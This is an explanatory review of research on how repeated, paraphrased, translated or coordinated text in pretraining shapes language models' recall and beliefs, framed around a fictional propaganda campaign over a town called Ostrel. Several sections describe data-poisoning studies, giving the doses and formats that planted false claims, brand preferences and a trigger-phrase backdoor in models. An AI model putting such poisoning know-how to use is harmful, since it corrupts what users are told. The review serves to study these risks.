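Wei and colleagues' invented biographies show that a model's recall of a memorized fact can depend heavily on the text that surrounded it in training. Each biography gives a person's birthplace, university, occupation and other details in a fixed template. After 16 identical copies of a biography, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could almost always supply a missing detail if the prompt contained the rest. It was much less accurate when the prompt gave only the person's name. A user who asks a chatbot about a politician normally gives a name and a question, not the surrounding article.

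The researchers then trained another model on paraphrases of the biographies instead of exact copies. With many copies, the 8-billion-parameter version answered name-only prompts better than the model trained on identical text. Varied wording made the fact easier to recall when answering a new question, even though the model had seen each wording less often.

This did not work for every kind of content. When the team inserted paraphrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model could not answer the original questions. For Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, the researchers inserted identical copies of items as multiple-choice questions, then tested the same items as sentences with a blank to fill. Accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. Wei and colleagues suggest that a few test items are too little for a model to learn the task, so it memorizes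 the text without being able to use it. The experiment doesn't show whether a political claim might behave like a biographical detail or like a test answer.

### Paraphrases and retellings

Longer documents allow a closer look because they can be explained as well as reworded. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 36 research papers, court opinions and medical case reports published after the end of the training data for OLMo 2, an earlier model family from the Allen Institute for AI. They continued training OLMo 2 on the documents, on paraphrases of them, or on "auxiliary views", which present the same material as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers.

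To approximate real pretraining, they resumed the 7-billion-parameter model's original training run for 100 steps. Every version of the experiment included the same number of tokens about the documents. In the table, a log-probability closer to zero means the model assigned a higher probability to the document's own phrases. The answer to a factual question is stated in the document, while an inference question requires combining statements.

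| Text about the documents | Log-probability of the document's phrases | Factual questions right | Inference questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −16.30 | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original only, repeated | −10.00 | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and auxiliary views | −9.56 | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | −11.99 | 42.3% | 50.9% |

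The model that read only auxiliary views was the worst of the four trained models at predicting the document's phrases but the best at answering questions about it. Measuring memorization alone would make it look as if it had learned the least. This is the clearest evidence that a model can learn more of a document's content while memorizing less of its wording, although this model scored only 5 percentage points higher on factual questions than the one trained on repeats of the original.

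The auxiliary views add examples, comparisons and context to a document, so they differ from paraphrases in more than variety of wording. The smallest model (1 billion parameters) gained little from them, and the benefit grew from 7 billion parameters upwards. Which model wrote the views mattered much less. Lee, Huang and colleagues tried 11 ways of generating them, with large and small models, and factual accuracy stayed between 38.5 and 40.5 per cent. If the result extends to propaganda, a government would not need a leading model to rewrite its messages.

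A smaller experiment with six documents compared repeating the original text with paraphrasing it. Repetition improved the 7-billion-parameter model's performance on inference questions for about 20 exposures, after which the model overfitted and got worse. Alternating between the original and nine paraphrases extended the improvement to about 40 exposures.

Those numbers depend on the batch size, the number of text sequences processed before each weight update, which was 64. With batches of 256, plain repetition remained stable and did nearly as well as paraphrase on inference questions, probably because each batch contained more unrelated text. On factual questions, paraphrase did slightly worse at that size in two of the models. For the smallest model, paraphrase was mildly harmful even with small batches.

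Differences in batch size may explain why earlier studies disagreed. Lee, Huang and colleagues recount that Allen-Zhu and Li raised recall of biographical facts from 9.7 to 96.6 per cent by adding paraphrases, with batches of 96, while Chang and colleagues found that paraphrase reduced factual learning with batches of 2,048. Large-scale pretraining more closely resembles the second case. Further copies of a news story therefore do not always stop having an effect after twenty exposures, and rewording a story sentence by sentence may add little in a commercial training run. But retelling the material in new genres still helped in the experiment that resumed OLMo 2's own training, with batches of 1,024.

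### Translations as duplicates

A translation shares almost no words with its original, so a model that learns only from wording should treat the two as unrelated. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 educational web pages and their machine translations into Chinese, French and German. The study computed each page's gradient, the direction in which training on that page would adjust the model's weights. In weak models, a page and its translation had gradients no more alike than those of two unrelated English pages. In stronger models, the translation's gradient was consistently closer to the original's.

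Kazdan and colleagues use this to estimate how many independent examples a training set really contains. If *n* documents express *K* distinct meanings in different ways, each equally often, the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+\rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

Here *ρ* is the share of a document's effect that depends on its meaning rather than its wording. It runs from 0 to 1 and rises as models improve. If 1,000 documents express 100 meanings in ten versions each, they have the same effect as about 500 independent documents when *ρ* is 0.1, 167 when it is 0.5, and 91 when it is 1. At 1, the model responds only to meaning, so it learns almost nothing from versions after the first.

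This redundancy wastes a developer's computing power, but it could help a campaign, since all versions of the message adjust the weights in a common direction. In the mathematical model behind the formula, the meaning parts of the updates add up in full, while the wording parts point in different directions and largely cancel. With *ρ* at 0.2, the wording part of a single document's update is twice as large as the meaning part, but when the updates from 100 versions are summed, the meaning part is five times as large. The calculation ignores that each further version has less effect once the model predicts the message well.

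It is less certain whether the shared direction reflects the pages' claims or only their subject. A page and its translation share a subject, names and numbers as well as claims. Kazdan and colleagues compared such pairs with pages on unrelated subjects, but did not compare pages that contradict each other on the same subject. A Marenian report that the army liberated Ostrel and a Tolvian report that it invaded might also produce similar gradients, because both concern the same town, army and day. Similar gradients therefore can't show whether a model has combined several versions of a claim or only learned that people write about Ostrel.

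The evidence about the effect on training is also indirect. The team lacked the resources to train models large enough to recognize translations, so they used exact repeats in place of translations and trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters. They found that having too few distinct documents harms larger models more than smaller ones. They didn't test how training on several translations of a news story changes a model's answers.

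Shilov and colleagues found that paraphrases barely strengthen a model's memory of a passage, while Kazdan and colleagues found that strong models respond to translations much as they do to originals. These results are compatible, because a hundred translations of the Ostrel report could raise the probability a model gives the report's claims in every language without helping it recite the Marenian text.

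### Attitudes that no sentence states

Propaganda often conveys an attitude without asserting it. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can pick up a belief from reactions that never state it. They fine-tuned ten open models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, all written as if by someone with the same belief about themselves, for example that they are incapable or lovable. At most 1.2 per cent of the reactions contained a word naming the belief.

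The models then chose among six replies to new situations, including questions about how they explain events or what they remember. The share of replies that matched the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points from a starting average of 16.7 per cent. Training on neutral replies didn't produce this increase, and similarity between training and test sentences explained little of it.

The training also affected unrelated tasks. Both versions answered some factual questions correctly when they had to choose an answer. On those questions, models trained on reactions from the "incapable" belief picked "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as models trained on the opposite belief. Wu, Li and colleagues use "belief" only to mean a consistent pattern of responses and make no claim about experience.

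The reactions shared a point of view but were all worded differently, so repetition of a sentence can't explain the result. By analogy, many differently worded articles that all assume one government has good intentions might teach a model that assumption even if no article states it.

However, the conditions of the experiment favoured such learning. The reactions were synthetic, they made up all of the fine-tuning text, and the models learned to give them as their own replies. The shift in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 22.0 to 16.5 points when the researchers presented the same sentences as another person's thoughts, and to 11.2 when they presented them as examples on a therapy worksheet. News articles are closer to these last two cases, where the shift was smaller.

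Hubble offers limited evidence on what happens when such material is only a tiny part of pretraining. Wei and colleagues inserted chats written to reflect a personality and asked models to match each username with one of ten personality descriptions. The models did little better than chance. When they instead had to choose the username that fitted a description, the best result was 34 per cent after 64 copies, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The models had learned some information that the chats did not state, but far less than in the fine-tuning experiment.

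### A political message in many versions

These results suggest that hundreds of identical or lightly edited reprints of the Ostrel report would mainly make the model more likely to write the agency's own sentences, including "liberated". Interviews, explainers, school materials and translations that repeat the claim about casualties in new forms would do more to make that claim appear in answers to questions the agency didn't anticipate. They would also survive deduplication more easily, and a count of near-duplicates would miss most of them.

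Varied wordings of a claim can arise without a propagandist, because journalists routinely rewrite press releases in their own words. This variety helps a model learn a true claim as much as a false one. State-coordinated media may teach both the wording and the claim, since a script fixes the key phrases while local outlets add their own commentary.

Few of these experiments used political text. The evidence comes from books, invented biographies, court opinions, educational web pages and remarks about late buses. A more direct test would train separate copies of one model on identical reprints, edited reprints or retellings of a political report, with the same number of tokens for each copy. Hubble already includes a suitable measure of wording. It takes pairs of sentences with the same meaning, only one of which was in the training data, and checks which one the model assigns a higher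 probability. The same comparison would work for sentences that differ only in using "liberated" or "captured", and questions worded differently from the report would test whether the model had learned the claim.

Most of the experiments also taught facts that no other document disputed. Wu, Li and colleagues came closest to including a dispute when they replaced some training replies with replies written from a different belief. This weakened the trained belief more than adding the same number of neutral replies did. A model trained on web text about Ostrel would likewise be trained on both the agency's account and the hospital's count of forty dead.

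## Whether a repeated false claim displaces a true one

When a training set contains two conflicting accounts of Ostrel, the number of copies of each should matter, because pretraining fits a model's probabilities to the frequencies in its text. If 300 pages report no civilian deaths and 100 report forty, training pushes the probability of "none" towards 75 per cent, whichever account is true. The model could still give the true answer more probability than its share of the copies, for example because that answer fits the rest of the training data. In experiments with planted falsehoods, models have modestly favoured correct answers over inconsistent errors, but usually not over a consistent false account.

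### Fifty-two facts with false rivals

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on passages about 52 well-known facts. They paired each true answer with a plausible false one. For example, a passage might name either the cheetah or the tiger as the fastest animal. The passages imitated news, encyclopedias, forums, social media and academic prose, and 10, 50, 90 or 100 per cent of them contained the false answer.

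To measure a model's preference, the researchers compared the log-probabilities of the two answers:

$$\Delta LL = \log p(y^{+} \mid x) - \log p(y^{-} \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the question, *y*⁺ the true answer and *y*⁻ the false one. If the model gives the true answer a probability of 0.2 and the false one 0.6, the difference in log probability is about −1.1. Any negative value means that the false answer is more probable. This measure always ranks one answer above the other, so the researchers also sorted the models' written answers into correct, false and ambiguous (matching neither option).

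When a tenth of the passages were false, 5 to 9 per cent of the written answers were false. The rate rose to between 27 and 33 per cent when half the passages were false, and exceeded 55 per cent when nine tenths or more were false, peaking at about 64 per cent in the largest model. Ambiguous answers stayed at about 25 to 35 per cent throughout, so false answers mostly replaced correct ones.

According to the paper's results section, only the higher levels of poisoning flip over 55 per cent of responses, although the abstract claims this for the whole range from 50 to 100 per cent. With equal numbers of true and false passages, correct answers must have made up between 32 and 48 per cent of the total, so they were at least about as common as false ones.

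At every level, the rate of false answers was about 0.6 to 0.7 times the share of false passages. This would be expected if the models roughly reproduced the frequencies in the text. But the share is for the whole training set and doesn't show how the false passages were distributed among the facts. If they all concerned the same few facts, the models may have seen only the false answer for each one and learned it without any conflicting text.

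The training text also contained only these facts, with roughly 900 passages on each, so the percentages aren't shares of a realistic corpus. The closest real equivalent to the 50 per cent condition is a question on which half of the relevant pages give the false answer, but a real training set would also contain billions of pages about other things.

Models' preferences often stayed stable across several saved versions, then shifted abruptly to the false answer. When every passage was false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. If pretraining works the same way, a campaign could have almost no measurable effect until a few more copies make the model switch to the false answer.

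To find where in the model the change occurred, Churina and colleagues converted the intermediate state at each layer of processing into token scores. In the 3-billion-parameter version, which has 36 layers, the false answers overtook the true ones mainly in the last dozen. At the final layer, the true answer led by an average of between 3 and 4 points when a tenth of the passages were false, but trailed by 1.5 when half were false and by 7.3 when all were. The true answer trailed on average when half the passages were false, even though at most a third of the written answers were false.

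The researchers then replaced one layer's state, at the last token of the question, with the state from a model that hadn't seen the false passages. This technique, called activation patching, restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8 per cent of cases. It worked less well when the model preferred the false answer more strongly. The replacement brings in information from an unaffected model, so its success doesn't show that the affected model still stores the true answer.

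The training damaged the models in other ways. Early versions justified their false answers fluently, for instance by stating that helium has four protons, but later versions fell into repetitive loops. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, dropped much further than after training without false passages. Such heavy training on a few facts poorly represents ordinary pretraining, where most text has nothing to do with the claim.

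### Scattered errors and a consistent false rule

The Qwen models had already learned the true answers. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, removed that advantage by training models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the training set, the errors were random, such as simplifying 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* to 2*x* + 11 instead of 2*x* + 15. In another, all the errors for a given type of problem followed a single false rule, such as expanding *a*(*b* + *c*) to *ab* + *c*.

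An earlier version of the paper measured preference by comparing the correct solution with one wrong solution. This pairwise measure can make a model look as if it prefers the truth when it only reproduces frequencies. Suppose that half of the solutions to a kind of problem are correct and the other half are spread evenly over ten different errors. A model that matches these frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.05, so the correct solution wins every comparison. Krestnikov therefore replaced the measure with one that adds up all the errors the generator could have produced:

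$$S = \frac{p}{p + q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_n}$$

Here *S* is the correct solution's share, *p* is the probability the model assigns to that solution, and each *q* is the probability it assigns to one of the *n* possible errors. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in the training set scores exactly 50 per cent, however many possible errors there are.

| Parameters | Random errors: pairwise measure | Random errors: share for correct solution | One false rule: share for correct solution |
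|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, correct solutions received 59.0 per cent of the probability against random errors, a much smaller advantage than the pairwise measure suggested. Against one consistent false rule, they had no advantage at any model size. The figures in the last column are slightly below 50 mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to get a higher probability. Small models spread much of their probability over solutions that never appeared in training, so their low shares against random errors aren't evidence that they favour false solutions. In a related test with no errors in the training set, the smallest model gave correct solutions only 64.1 per cent of the probability.

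The new measure also undermined the explanation in the paper's title. Krestnikov had proposed that models prefer correct mathematics because one compact system is easier to compress than a collection of unrelated errors. The main evidence came from training sets that had several false rules and applied one at random to each problem. Going from one false rule to two raised the correct solution's win rate from 47 to 79 per cent. On the new measure, its share was 47.9 per cent with one rule and 47.8 with two, so the apparent improvement came from splitting the probability of a false answer between two alternatives. A second experiment, with false rules that took more information to store, failed for much the same reason. Krestnikov withdrew both as evidence and now treats compression only as a possible interpretation.

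The contrast between random and consistent errors held in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. Correct solutions received 54.5 to 56.8 per cent against random errors and 49.3 to 50.7 per cent against one false rule. In the one exception to the result for consistent errors, the correct answer received 55.6 per cent in the 86-million-parameter model against a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution. Krestnikov can't yet explain which consistent falsehoods a model will resist.

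When errors followed a consistent false rule, the number of copies mattered a great deal. The smallest model preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of pairs when 60 per cent of the solutions followed the rule, and in 90 per cent of pairs when 80 per cent did. The pairwise measure is fair here because each problem has only one false solution. Random errors had less effect, even in large numbers. With four random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct one a probability of 36.1 per cent, compared with the 20 per cent that frequency alone would predict.

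Krestnikov repeated the experiment with 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, mixing true and altered text in equal amounts. The consistent alterations changed every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". The models preferred the true paragraph in 45.9 to 48.7 per cent of pairs, so they showed no resistance to a consistent falsehood in natural text either. When random names replaced the originals, the models preferred the true paragraph about 70 per cent of the time. Krestnikov draws no conclusion from that figure, because a model that only reproduced frequencies would prefer the true paragraph in nearly every pair. The Wikipedia test therefore can't show whether models resist scattered errors in ordinary prose.

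### How far a government's account resembles a false rule

A government script resembles the consistent condition because it gives hundreds of outlets the same version of an event. Rumours and honest mistakes are more likely to contradict one another. In that respect, coordinated falsehoods should be more likely than an equal number of independent ones to displace a true claim in a model.

A false account can even gain an advantage over a larger number of truthful reports if it is more consistent. Suppose that 40 per cent of pages about Ostrel say no civilian died, while the other 60 per cent are evenly divided among four estimates: 35, 38, 40 and 43. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives "none" a probability of 0.4 and each estimate 0.15. If it always writes the most likely answer, it will say that no civilian died, although most pages report deaths. The same arithmetic distorted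 the pairwise measure, but here it favours the false claim. Asking whether any civilians died would avoid the problem, because all four estimates support the same answer.

In other ways, a political claim is unlike a false rule of algebra. A model can learn the rule once and apply it to thousands of problems, whereas a report on Ostrel concerns one event. A ministry's denials of civilian deaths after every battle are more like the rule. False political claims also conflict with other text, such as hospital records and interviews with relatives. Krestnikov imitated this by adding calculations that checked the false rule's results. The correct side's win rate rose from about half to between 60.5 and 70.9 per cent, though this test used only the pairwise measure.

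A model might also learn which pages are unreliable. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) argues that this would help it predict text, because false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of labelled news articles, two events from the same article were both marked false about twice as often as expected by chance. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because many of the "false" events may be ones that the article correctly denies. Such labels usually record whether an article presents an event as having happened.

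Even if models do track the reliability of sources, copying text onto other sites could hide its origin. Waight and colleagues found Chinese state wording on the sites of a machinery maker and a biotechnology company, where little else on the page would mark it as propaganda. Models may also favour official text because of its style. Krestnikov cites earlier research in which models trained on conflicting information favoured the more formal and polished version.

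Longer training doesn't steadily improve a model's ability to tell true claims from plausible false ones. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) took versions of models saved during pretraining and gave them examples of obviously true claims and obviously false ones, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". It then tested them on surprising truths and common misconceptions. As pretraining continued, the models alternated between tracking what was true and what sounded true. A propagandist's plausible account of a battle would resemble the misconceptions more than the claim about Japan.

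### False claims in ordinary web text

The experiments so far used artificial training sets. Zhang, Rando and colleagues ran an early test with ordinary web text in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024). They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. Invented conversations between a user and an assistant made up 0.1 per cent of the tokens, and the rest came from web text. The conversations consistently favoured one product over its competitor or got a factual comparison wrong, for example by saying that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. The training data therefore contained true claims about Everest as well as the false one.

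The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, using data that contained no planted text. On new wordings of the questions, the models still preferred the planted answers more often than models not trained on the conversations. The effect did not require a trigger phrase, so it could reach any user who asked about the subject.

The planted text was highly repetitive. It filled 100 million tokens with only 100 comparisons, each with 40 training questions. If a typical conversation had 50 tokens, each question would have appeared about 500 times. Zhang and colleagues didn't vary that number for these claims, so their experiment can't show how many copies were necessary. The amount of text was also very large for so few claims. The same share of a training set the size of Olmo 3's, 0.1 per cent, would be 5.9 billion tokens, or about 12 million articles of 500 tokens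 each.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested smaller amounts in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They planted a preference for one of two brands, such as Boeing over Airbus, in the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The table shows the increase in how often the largest model preferred the promoted brand, compared with a model trained without the planted text. The figures are averages over three pairs of brands.

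| Planted share of training tokens | Before post-training | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | +11.2 points | +2.3 points |
| 0.01% | +18.7 points | +3.3 points |
| 0.1% | +19.0 points | +2.6 points |

A hundredfold increase in planted text less than doubled the effect, and nearly all of the gain came from the first tenfold increase. This suggests that a campaign gains little from further copies once it has shifted a model's preference.

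Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points at the highest dose, while the largest kept 2.6 of 19.0. The largest model kept none of the effect when the planted text had no question-and-answer labels, which news articles also lack. Each brand pair had only 20 test items, too few for firm conclusions about differences of two or three points.

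A model's choice between Boeing and Airbus is also easier to influence than its answer about a known fact. Without planted text, the models preferred each brand about half the time, so there was no established answer to displace. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to testing a false claim against a true one, but they report the size of the effect only in charts and combine many comparisons.

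A widely cited 2025 study found that 250 documents are enough to poison models of very different sizes. The poisoning made the models malfunction in response to a trigger phrase, which doesn't show that their beliefs changed.

### Plausible claims and well-established facts

Some true answers are harder to displace than others. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B, already post-trained as an assistant, on 24 false claims, one at a time. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

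Some false claims contradicted recent events covered in the model's original training data. One was that a 2022 amendment on abortion in Kansas had narrowly passed, when voters had rejected it. The model usually adopted such claims. It used them in related tasks and mostly kept to them even when the researchers told it that it had been trained on something false.

Claims that contradicted basic science were less stable. After training on documents saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The original model's probability of giving the false answer explained about 60 per cent of the variation in how well training instilled the claims. Most political disputes are more like the Kansas vote than the law of gravity, because they concern events that could plausibly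 have gone either way.

For the more plausible claims, repeating a much smaller set of documents worked about as well as using 40,000 different ones. For one implausible claim, 2,000 documents shown twenty times each produced the false answer 50 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for 40,000 documents shown once each. Repeating the same text may therefore be enough for a believable claim about a recent event, while a claim that conflicts with common knowledge needs more varied text.

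The conditions favoured the false claims because the planted documents came at the end of training, all agreed with one another, and made up half of the new text. False answers typically began to appear after 2,000 to 10,000 documents on a single claim, which is more coverage than most events receive.

### A real false story and its correction

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) used real Facebook posts. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people for all kinds of fire offences, and had charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

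The researchers continued pretraining a Qwen model on 256,000 tokens, 1.76 per cent of them from 100 passages based on the posts. They then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson. The model reported arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. The result is based on one false story and three training runs, which produced 5, 2 and 8 such answers out of 12 each.

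The false claim about arrests appeared in more answers than the figure 183 did. Only 7 of the 15 answers gave that figure, while others reported 13, 18 or 133 arrests, so a fact-checker who searched only for 183 would have missed most of the false answers. In a follow-up with invented passages, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that described 24 "arrests for arson" led to false reports of arrests in 58.3 per cent of answers, although 24 was the correct number of people charged. Passages that gave the inflated figure but described charges led to no false reports of arrests.

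Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether true text can displace a falsehood that a model has already learned. They trained models on false statements about capital cities, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". The false answers became somewhat more common after further training on unrelated text, but training on the true statements removed them. In one experiment, the corrected models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4 per cent of direct comparisons.

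The correction did not always restore the models' ability to use the fact. In a game with eight cities, a model answered yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was in a given group, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick a city. For models that had learned false capitals in place of true ones, the rule picked the right city only 10.8 per cent of the time after correction, slightly worse than guessing. For models that had seen only true statements, the figure was 88.4 per cent after the same further training. The damage was much smaller when the original training had included the true statements alongside the false ones, as web text usually does. For those models, the figure was 82.7 per cent after correction, and they did not perform consistently worse than models that had never seen the false statements.

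## What repetition does to a model's confidence

Selective copying can make a model confident in an account that most independent witnesses reject. Suppose that 100 people who saw the fighting in Ostrel each publish an account of it. Seventy write that Marenian troops fired first, and 30 that Tolvian troops did. Marenian outlets reprint each of the 30 accounts until it appears on ten pages, while nobody reprints the other 70. The web now holds 300 pages that blame Tolvia and 70 that blame Marenia. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives "Tolvia" a probability of

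$$\frac{300}{300+70} \approx 0.81$$

although only 30 per cent of the witnesses support that answer.

More generally, let *s* be the share of independent accounts that support a claim. If each of those accounts appears on *k* pages and every other account on one, the claim's share of the pages is

$$q = \frac{ks}{ks + (1-s)}$$

| Pages for each account that blames Tolvia | Share of pages that blame Tolvia |
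|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 46% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 100 | 98% |

The minority view becomes the majority of the text once each account supporting it appears on three pages. Only uneven repetition has this effect, because if outlets on both sides reprinted every account ten times, the view's share would stay at 30 per cent. Deduplication that cut the ten pages to three would lower the model's probability from 81 to 56 per cent, still nearly double the share of witnesses who support the view.

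### Calibration to text and calibration to the world

The model in this example is perfectly calibrated to its training text. If it had to predict which army other pages on the subject from the same crawl blame, "Tolvia" would be right 81 per cent of the time, which matches the probability the model gives that answer.

Calibration to the world can be measured only over many disputes. Suppose investigators eventually find the copied side right in 30 of 100 disputes with the same pattern of witnesses and copies. The model backs that side every time with 81 per cent confidence but is right only 30 per cent of the time, so it is overconfident, with an expected calibration error of 0.51.

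Even 30 per cent probably overstates the chance that the copied account is true. If the witnesses were independent and each had a 60 per cent chance of being right, a split of 70 to 30 would favour the majority's account by about 11 million to one. Real witnesses stand in the same places and talk to one another, so the evidence is never that strong. Still, the share of accounts that support a claim is only a rough estimate of the probability that it is true.

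According to *Know When You're Wrong*, the two kinds of calibration agree if the training data is representative of the task, as it must be. Copying one side's accounts makes the data unrepresentative without making the model any worse at predicting text.

Testing a model on more text of the same kind can't reveal this problem. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that calibration error fell steadily as models trained on text generated from formal grammars. That result concerns how well the models predicted tokens. The text doesn't describe the outside world, so it can't misrepresent it.

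### Why real models depart from the frequencies

The 81 per cent is a baseline, and a real model could end up above or below it, partly because training may give some sources more weight than others. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) raise this possibility in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. Such weighting corrects for copying only when the weights track reliability. If each page from a Marenian outlet had a fifth of the effect of a witness's own page, the 300 copies would count as 60 and the probability of "Tolvia" would fall to 46 per cent. But if the outlets' polished style doubled the effect of each page, the probability would rise to 90 per cent.

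In Krestnikov's arithmetic experiments, frequency alone would predict correct solutions 50 per cent of the time. When the errors were random, the larger models gave correct solutions slightly more often than that. When a digit in the problem determined which error appeared, models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters could learn the link, and their share of correct solutions fell to between 43 and 45 per cent.

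When only the correct solution and the planted error are compared, the 474-million-parameter model still gave the correct solution 65 per cent of the probability. The lower share therefore doesn't mean that the models gave the planted error more probability than the correct solution. The rest of the shortfall came from probability spread over other possible errors. The saved results contain ratios but no absolute probabilities, so Krestnikov can't tell whether the models had become more likely to follow the false system or only less confident of the right answer.

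### Facts that appear only once

Repetition can also make a model more reliable, as the birthday example showed. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved an earlier version of that result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their version covers arbitrary facts, such as a birthday or what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement of this kind.

The argument starts from the Good-Turing estimate, a statistical method from 1953. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is about 20 per cent. Likewise, if 20 per cent of the documents in a training set state a fact that appears nowhere else, about 20 per cent of future documents will state facts that the training set lacks. A calibrated model must therefore assign about 20 per cent of its probability to statements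 absent from its training set. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

In its simplest form, the theorem holds for at least 99 per cent of training sets:

$$h \ge \frac{F_1}{n} - M - \frac{300\,T}{I} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here *h* is the share of generated statements that are hallucinations, *F*₁ is the number of facts that appear exactly once among *n* documents, and *M* is the model's miscalibration. *T* is the number of true facts and *I* the number of possible inventions. Suppose a million documents contain 200,000 facts that appear exactly once, and there are 100,000 possible inventions for every true fact. At least 0.200 − 0.003 − 0.007, or 19 per cent, of a perfectly calibrated model's statements are then hallucinations.

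Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability occur about that often in natural text. This is calibration to text rather than to facts, but the two don't differ in their theorem because it assumes that the training text contains no errors. The theorem therefore doesn't cover copied falsehoods, which they treat as a separate cause of false answers. It also assumes that the documents are independent samples, and ten reprints of one press release are not independent.

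The formula implies that a developer can reduce hallucination by lowering the number of facts that appear only once or by accepting a less well-calibrated model. Kalai and Vempala point out that post-training seems to do the second, since it reduces hallucination and worsens calibration.

### Repeating examples on purpose

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested whether deliberate repetition produces that trade-off. They began with very simple models that choose each item based only on the one before it, and trained them on facts about films, such as the actor, director and year. As the share of monofacts, which are facts that appear exactly once in the training data, rose from zero to 100 per cent, the hallucination rate climbed from about zero to about 50 per cent.

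They then counted 312 of the examples, about 6 per cent of the data, twice. This increased miscalibration and in some cases halved the hallucination rate. When they counted every example twice, the effect disappeared because the relative frequencies were the same as in the original data. The relative frequencies in the Ostrel case would also stay the same if both sides' accounts were reprinted equally.

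For a more realistic test, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four language models on 10,000 invented biographies, each with seven details such as a birth date and an employer. They controlled how often each biography appeared. In one training set, 27.65 per cent of the facts were monofacts, meaning they appeared only once. After two thirds of the training, the researchers began showing a random 5 per cent of the examples ten times each. In T5-small, the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40 per cent while miscalibration rose.

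The improvement had a drawback. When the researchers prompted the model for a particular detail, such as someone's birthday, its error rate stayed about where it had been before the repetition began. Under ordinary training, that error rate kept falling, although the model continued to hallucinate more when it wrote freely.

Timing mattered, and it worked in opposite ways in the two families of models.

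| Models | Repetition early in training | Repetition late in training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small and T5-large | Little or no change in hallucination | Less hallucination | Little or no change |
| GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large | 8–10% less hallucination | More hallucination | Little or no change |

The GPT-2 results are a better guide to chatbots than the T5 results because GPT-2, like most current chatbots, continues a text, while T5 uses separate components to read its input and write its output. Repetition benefits GPT-2 much less than T5, and late repetition harms it.

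This is still the strongest evidence that duplicates can help, and Miao and Kearns see it as a challenge to removing them everywhere. They think repetition concentrates probability on facts the model has learned well, so the model less often produces statements it is uncertain about. That could lower the hallucination rate without adding any knowledge, because a model that keeps producing the same few true biographies makes few false statements.

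The researchers warn that a model may become biased towards whatever its developers repeat. In their experiment, the repeated examples were true and chosen at random. A government that repeats its own reports chooses them for a purpose, and some may be false. Repetition would concentrate probability on those reports in the same way, so the model would state them more readily and more confidently.

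### Popular answers and confident answers

Several recent studies measure how a model's confidence varies with the popularity of its answer. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. They measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens. They couldn't inspect the training data, so they counted how many Wikipedia articles mention both the question's subject and the answer.

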